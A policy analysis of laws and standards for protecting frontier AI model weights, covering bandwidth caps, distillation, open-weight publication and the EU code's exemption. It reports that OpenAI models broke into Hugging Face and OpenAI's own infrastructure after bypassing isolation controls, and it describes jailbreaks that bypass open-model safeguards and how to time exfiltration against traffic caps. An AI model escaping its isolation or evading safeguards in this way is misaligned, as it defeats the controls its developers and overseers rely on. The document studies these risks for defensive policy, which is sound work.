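AI models are becoming useful to attackers, so a fixed list of controls protects less each year. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

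Models that are better at exploiting known software flaws help attackers even if they find no new ones. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack machines that lack it. If a model can work out the attack in hours, a company that installs updates once a month gives thieves weeks to use it. That company might still comply with a rule on regular updates like the one in the EU code.

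Small teams of hackers already benefit from AI. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI using Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so this was a test and not a theft, but their firm had far fewer resources than a state.

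A developer's own models can also attack it from inside. OpenAI has disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, after bypassing the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for testing. The SL5 draft counts such models as insiders, but its first version contains no measures specifically for them.

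The head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, similarly named Claude Mythos as a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in attackers' abilities (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). In December the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

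These changes also make RAND's attacker classes harder to tell apart. Ten professionals with strong AI tools may soon be able to do what once took a hundred, so a company that plans for RAND's original OC3 attacker could be planning for too weak an opponent. The EU code handles this fairly well because it defines criminal attackers by the size of their team and budget. As tools improve, €1 million buys more capability, and the developer's duty can grow accordingly, provided the AI Office reads the definition that way.

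In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Encryption had seemed the most durable item on any list of security requirements. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government designed to withstand future quantum computers, are not affected.

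Those newer standards replace the methods computers use to agree on a secret key or check a digital signature, so the weaknesses are probably in methods of that kind. If so, a spy who records a model's weights in transit between two data centres might one day recover the key and decrypt the whole file, even if the cipher itself is strong. Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. By then an old model would have lost most of its commercial value, but it could still help someone build a weapon.

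The episode shows a limit of every published list. The EU code specifies 256-bit security, a measure of strength, so a broken method should stop counting towards compliance. But a developer cannot tell that it has stopped complying if only officials and two of its competitors know of the weakness.

### A limit that ages slowly

A cap on outgoing data can slow a theft even when the defender doesn't know the attacker's methods. A thief with a stolen password, an unknown software flaw and a way to decrypt the weights still has to move the file. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

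The times in the table's second column are for a thief who first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte | The same model, shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

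The hotel chain Wyndham took two months to notice its second hack. In that time, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second could copy about two-thirds of the full weight file, which would probably be of little use, or all of a compressed copy with weeks to spare. A cap slows the theft, but someone still has to be monitoring the network to catch it.

The SL5 draft puts the cap on outgoing data in hardware so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. Thiergart and colleagues describe the cap as the limit that still holds when other defences have failed and nobody has detected the theft. They say its main assumption is that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A company can keep that output small by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out the answer.

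If a public service sends customers a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, its output is 32 megabits a second. At that rate a thief could take a terabyte in less than three days, but using the whole connection would cut off every customer and be noticed at once. A thief who hid in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 290 days. A cap on output therefore works much better when it is set close to normal traffic, because spare capacity would let a thief take data faster without cutting off customers.

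Extra copies of the weights weaken the protection of a bandwidth cap. If ten data centres each hold the weights behind a cap of 1 megabit a second, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in about nine days instead of 93. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum time for extracting the weights from all sites combined and let developers choose the caps. A minimum set in days would also stay meaningful as models grow or shrink.

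The cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the SL5 draft combines it with guarded rooms and a rule that nobody may be alone in them.

### What a minimum achieves against a state

The best argument for a legal minimum is that it stops most attackers and raises costs for the rest. By RAND's figures, a government could have stolen a model like Gemini Ultra with a standard OC4 operation for about 5 percent of the model's reported training cost, so a law requiring SL3 would not have made the theft uneconomical. With SL4 protection, the government would have needed an OC5 operation, at perhaps five times the training cost.

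Frontier models now cost more to develop, which makes theft more attractive to attackers at every level. But spy agencies are limited by more than money, because even the strongest states can run only a few OC5 operations and have many other targets. A legal minimum also improves security at the worst-protected developer, which spies will target first if several companies have similar models and which voluntary standards help least.

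The argument against a legal minimum is that it may give false assurance. A minister who hears that every laboratory meets the standard may wrongly assume that a dangerous model is safe from theft by China and allow its development to continue. A company may also relax its security, since it can point to its compliance after a theft. Lawmakers can reduce both risks by making the rule state its limits. For example, a certificate could say that the protections should stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders but are not expected to stop a targeted state operation. Anthropic's August risk report was candid about the company's protections in roughly this way.

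Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories spend too little on security for the risks they describe and should be required to do more. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and tented areas in its offices, that Anthropic has recruited intelligence officers to watch for risks among its own staff, and that Meta bars employees outside its Superintelligence Lab from the lab's building. No weight-security law required these measures, and they have not been enough to get the two leading companies past SL3, which supports Neuberger's argument for requiring more.

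### What only governments can supply

A legal duty on companies cannot give them powers that only a state has. For example, a private employer vetting an applicant can check public records and interview referees, but it cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier scheme as the closest that private vetting can feasibly get to government clearances, and leave open whether it is good enough. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information or new legislation.

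Governments also control some of the best equipment. The draft notes that the NSA certifies network encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only for the government and its contractors. A government programme that certifies trusted chip factories is restricted in the same way. A statute could open both to frontier developers in exchange for stricter duties. The cryptography announcement suggests that officials who know which methods are weak could also help by warning developers privately before they can publish a rule.

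In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo argues that the threat comes from states and also from weaker attackers, whom AI models will increasingly help. In a later study, RAND similarly concluded that some measures for protecting research secrets at the top two levels might need government support and years of preparation.

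Government help also has limits. If reports of breaches at US agencies are right, hackers have got into the networks of the organisations that would advise the laboratories. A government that vets a company's staff and supplies its equipment gains influence over the company, which some developers will resist after the June export order. These are reasons to write the terms of this help into law, but they do not show that companies could manage alone. The task force, whose advisers include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, does not assume that they can.

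### Taking a model without its weights

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, others could still take much of a model's value in two ways. The first is distillation, which means training a rival model on the original's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes billions of tokens taken through millions of requests, with resellers and grey-market proxies hiding who sent them, and says the practice greatly shortened development times and lowered training costs.

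A cap on outgoing data would not prevent distillation. Ten billion tokens come to about 40 gigabytes, or 4 percent of a one-terabyte weight file, and they leave as ordinary answers to customers. The clauses on weights in California's and New York's laws do not apply either, because nobody has transferred the file. Developers can check who their customers are and hide the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training a rival, but these defences can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move a model's reasoning into another model, which could have made distillation cheaper.

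A distilled model imitates the original but may not match it, so the weights are still more valuable to an attacker. However, distillation is cheaper and less risky than an OC4 operation, and it becomes more attractive by comparison as weights become harder to steal.

The second way is to steal the ideas behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for research insights, compared with 38 for weights in RAND's earlier study. An insight can be in source code, a chat message or an engineer's memory, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to get it. Ding's 2,000 pages would be about six megabytes of plain text, which would take less than a minute to send under a cap of 1 megabit a second.

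Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people see a complete idea. The first two of their five levels mostly extend normal business security, and the third adds formal classification of secrets and checks on insiders. The top two could involve isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. AI researchers are used to sharing results freely, so they might find this a greater burden than anything SL4 requires for the weights.

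Protecting insights would also be much harder to write into law than protecting weights. A statute can define model weights in a sentence, and an inspector can find the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which of its insights need protection, because that depends on how valuable the insight is and who might want it. A regulator could require a developer to keep a list of these insights and protect them, but the list would be one of the company's most valuable documents.

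## When the developer publishes the weights

All the rules on weight security leave developers free to publish their weights, even though a company may have to spend millions on protecting them from theft.

Whether a duty to secure model weights conflicts with the freedom to publish them depends on the reason for the duty. If the aim is to protect the company's property, they don't conflict, because owners may give their property away. But the main argument for a legal duty is that a stolen model could harm people outside the company, and a published one could harm them in the same way. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen can use a downloaded copy as easily as a stolen one. On that argument, a duty to guard weights is coherent only if a separate rule governs publication or the model is safe to publish.

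When the risk is hacking, secret theft of a model by a foreign government might be worse than publication. Publication gives the model to everyone, including people who defend computer networks, and they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a published model could help many more attackers and there is no quick fix for a disease.

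### What each rule does about publication

| Rule | Weights the developer must protect | Limit on publishing them |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Those not yet public, unless a better model is already downloadable | Only if the developer judges the risks acceptable |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model and the copies the developer controls | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Unreleased weights, as the developer's own framework describes | None, but large developers must disclose risk assessments |
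| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Nonpublic weights | A new risk assessment, published by the time of release |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Unpublished weights, through a licence to export them | None |

The EU code combines the two duties most clearly. A signatory must protect the weights until they are publicly available or securely deleted, and may put a model on the market only if the risks are acceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, a signatory whose model fails this test can, among other options, hold it back, restrict it through its licence, withdraw it or recall it. Only holding the model back works well for downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall published copies and a criminal will ignore the licence.

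The code also asks for safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. This requirement is hard for an open model to meet because a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses many of its safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A November report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A signatory would therefore need to show that its model's risks are acceptable with almost no safeguards.

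SB 1047 would have worked similarly. In the California Legislature's final text, neither the security clause nor the shutdown requirement covered copies that strangers had downloaded. Before release, though, a developer would have had to assess what later modifications could do, including the removal of safeguards, and could not have published a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability to users, so a developer could not have used a licence to make downloaders responsible for a dangerous model.

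The three state disclosure laws have no such limit. A large developer that reported a high catastrophic risk and published the weights anyway would probably break these laws only if its own framework prohibited doing so.

The FRONTIER Act would go slightly further. The U.S. House text lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in deployment that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model for a year would need to publish a new report when it released the weights, but the report could come out alongside them, too late for anyone to act on it. The bill would also let a company publish a model after a bad assessment, unless the Secretary of Commerce had already intervened over an imminent catastrophic risk.

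A rule limiting who may receive an item does little once anyone can have it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have had the oddest result, because its control on weights did not cover published ones. A developer might have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign partner but not to release it to the whole world.

### Working the EU exemption

The EU code does not require a developer to protect a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the code does not define "inferior", and the word is harder to apply than it looks. The scores below are invented, and higher means more capable.

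| Model | General ability | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model A | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Open model B | 75 | 45 | 65 |
| Private model X | 78 | 68 | 38 |
| Private model Y | 74 | 44 | 70 |
| Private model Z | 78 | 60 | 60 |

Model X is slightly worse than open model A in everything, so it is exempt, and its developer needs no Security Goal and none of the measures in Appendix 4 for it. The exemption covers only the version tested, because the code compares individual versions. If the developer fine-tuned X on hacking tasks and its score rose to 72, the new version would no longer be inferior to A, and the security duty would apply in full. A company that had relied on the exemption might then need many months to build defences for a model it already had.

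Model Y leads in only one dangerous field, biology. Its average score is 62.7, just below A's 63.3, so a developer that compared averages could call it inferior and leave it unprotected, even though it is better at biology than any model a thief could download. A field-by-field comparison would show that it needs protection.

The field-by-field reading fits the code's purpose much better. Under one recital, signatories are to interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, and Y leads in the kind of ability that creates such risk. The code also uses a field-by-field test elsewhere. Before a signatory may treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, the first model's scores must be no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific danger, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the signatory must allow a margin for measurement error.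 A developer could answer that the drafters deliberately chose a looser word for the security exemption. The AI Office could settle the matter by publishing a paragraph of guidance.

A field-by-field test should compare only the abilities that matter for the four dangers the code singles out. If it covered every ability, it would also be absurd, since a model that led only in translating poetry would need strict security.

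Model Z is a harder case. Open model A is better at hacking and open model B is better at biology, but no single open model is better at both. The developer must therefore protect Z, even though a thief could get stronger help in each field by downloading A and B. This is probably more security than the danger justifies, though one model that is good at both could be more useful than two specialized ones.

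eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5 percent at finding software flaws, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. At building working attacks from flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. How the two models compare at hacking therefore depends on which skill the developer tests.

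Small differences in scores can also be noise. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24 percent for the same model. A private model that scored 23 percent would beat GLM-5.2's first score but not its second.

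The developer does the testing, as with capability thresholds, and here it benefits from testing its own model lightly and the open rival thoroughly. The code's rules on testing effort would limit this, but an outside tester would be a better safeguard.

### How fast the exemption moves

Most 2026 estimates put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, though estimates vary by field and tester. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. In July, it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model at hacking, gaps of about six and four months.

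AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks, though AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so a regulator cannot use these figures to judge how far open models trail in biology.

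The ExploitBench scores show how such a gap affects a legal exemption. The scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 are eWeek's figures for building attacks, which appear to come from ExploitBench. Different testers ran the models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Weights | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public, June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Due to be public by 27 July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
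| GLM-5.3 | Public, about the end of August | 54.4% | eWeek |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Private | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Private | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Private | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Private | 78.0% | eWeek |

The best open score more than doubled in less than three months. In early July, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of every open model on this test, and by September both were behind GLM-5.3. If hacking were the only ability that counted, the code would have required the developers of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to protect those models' weights in July and exempted them two months later.

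Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it competes with Z.ai and sells models with stronger safeguards. But CAISI and the security firm Irregular also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

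Developers cannot build security that quickly. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 May 2026 with a five-month lead over the best open model, and only then starts building defences that take 18 months. The model becomes exempt around 1 October 2026, and the defences are ready on 1 November 2027, 13 months after the code stopped requiring them. A developer could be tempted to do little and wait for the exemption, but its next model will bring the duty back, and the code requires it to forecast when its models will reach the next tier of danger. The duty is effectively permanent for a company that always keeps its best model ahead of the open ones, and it never applies to one that always trails them.

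### Who moves it

The three open models in the table come from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Each time such a company publishes a stronger model, it can reduce what the EU code requires of developers in Europe and America, and European regulators have no say in when that happens.

The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the capability line set by open models would stop rising while closed models kept improving, so the code's security duty would apply to each closed model for longer.

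The committee also finds that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, as the NSA and other agencies had alleged in September. If so, distillation can trigger the exemption, which was not designed with copying in mind. Once a Chinese company publishes a model distilled from a closed American one, a second American developer whose model is slightly weaker than the published one no longer has to protect it under the code. The exemption still makes sense for that weaker model, because a thief can get a better one for free. But it makes the required level of security depend partly on how well other companies prevent distillation.

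### Protection before a planned release

A developer that intends to publish its weights still needs to keep them secret until release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If someone had stolen the weights and posted them on the first day, the delay would have been pointless.

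The EU code applies its full security duty until the day of publication, even if the company has announced a date. Strong protection is useful even when publication is two weeks away, because the developer cannot know whether it should publish until testing is finished. If the tests show that the model can give serious help with biological weapons, the developer has to change its plan and protect the weights for much longer. Once the developer has properly decided to publish, security keeps the weights secret only for the remaining days, so a regulator could reasonably accept weaker protection.

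Protecting the official file from tampering matters even more after publication, because an intruder who quietly alters it could put a hidden flaw into every copy that people download. The EU code's security commitment ends when the weights become public, and the state laws cover only unauthorised modification of unreleased weights. SB 1047's clause would have continued to cover unsafe changes to the developer's own copies after publication. A short rule requiring developers to sign published weights digitally, so that users can detect tampering, would cost very little.

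Staged release deliberately extends the period in which the weights are secret. A developer first offers the model as a service, perhaps only to vetted users, and publishes the weights later or never. The code lists this among its examples of safety measures. Moonshot AI staged its release of Kimi K3, launching the model on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July. Eleven days is enough to find some faults in a model's behaviour but not to repair much of the world's software. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders far longer. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

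A staged release depends on weight security, since a theft can end a stage at any time. The benefit of waiting also depends on competitors. A developer that holds back its weights for three months gains little safety if another company publishes an equally capable model after one month.

### A publication nobody chose

Someone other than the developer can also publish weights, as people who had received Meta's language model did in 2023. The EU code's duty to protect weights ends when they become publicly available for download, and the code does not require the developer to be the one who publishes them. A thief who posts a stolen model therefore ends the developer's duty to protect it. This is realistic because little is left to keep secret, and the Commission could still fine the developer for failing to protect the weights earlier.

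A more troubling side effect is that the stolen model would become the new point of comparison, and every weaker private model would be exempt. One break-in at the leading laboratory could reduce the protection the code requires at all its rivals. This would not happen if a spy agency kept the stolen weights to itself, since the public could not download them.

American state laws cover "unreleased" weights, and a developer whose model leaked has arguably still not released it. The FRONTIER Act covers "nonpublic" weights, and stolen weights are no longer nonpublic once they are online. The difference would matter if the leaked file were incomplete or disappeared within hours, because the developer would still have a good reason to guard the weights.

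SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act would both hold developers responsible for careless storage as well as deliberate release. SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered harm that a developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also mentions storage.

### Do these duties favour closed developers?

Companies that publish their models can argue that security duties burden them most. A company that sells access to a private model can pay for guards and vetting from its revenue, while an open developer gives its main product away and competes with anyone who hosts it. Open projects also rely on outside contributors, which makes background checks and strict access limits hard to apply.

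The duties to prevent theft are lighter for open developers than this suggests. These duties end on publication, so open developers must protect the weights for only weeks or months, while closed developers must do so for as long as they keep the model. The EU exemption also covers developers whose models are less capable than the best open model. Revenue thresholds exclude many of the rest. Even Z.ai, which makes the strongest open model, earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and would fall well below the $500 million at which California requires a framework.

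Limits on publication are a heavier burden, and here the objection is partly right, because an open developer has to show that its model is safe without the filters and account bans that a closed developer can rely on. This difference comes more from the facts than from bias in the rules. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The House committees cite an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

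A security duty without a limit on publication gives developers a small incentive to publish. A company that found the required protection too expensive could end the duty by posting the weights. Leading developers are unlikely to do this, since their income depends on selling access, but a company with an older model and few customers might. The state disclosure laws do not prevent this. The EU code prevents it for dangerous models, provided the developer judges the danger honestly.

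A ban on open models would also eliminate their benefits. AISI lists low cost, adaptation to particular tasks, private hosting that keeps data away from the developer, and some kinds of safety research that need direct access to weights. American companies already depend on open models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day, and that replacing one such model could take the delivery company DoorDash six months, by its own estimate.

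The chairmen of the two House committees responded by calling for a national effort to build American models that companies can download. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill with a similar aim. Lawmakers who want both strong American open models and strong protection for weights will have to decide which models are safe to publish, because a rule against theft leaves that choice to the company.

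The hardest cases will be models that match ones already available. If anyone can download a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability, stopping an American company from publishing its own prevents little harm. SB 1047 would have accepted this argument only partly. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere, unless the other source was a model large enough for the bill to cover. The FRONTIER Act similarly disregards the availability of information from another general-purpose AI model, but it also defines some catastrophic risks by "assistance that is not publicly available", which a developer could quote in its defence. A fairer test would measure how much a release adds, in each field, to what people can already download. This would need the careful comparison that the EU exemption now lacks.
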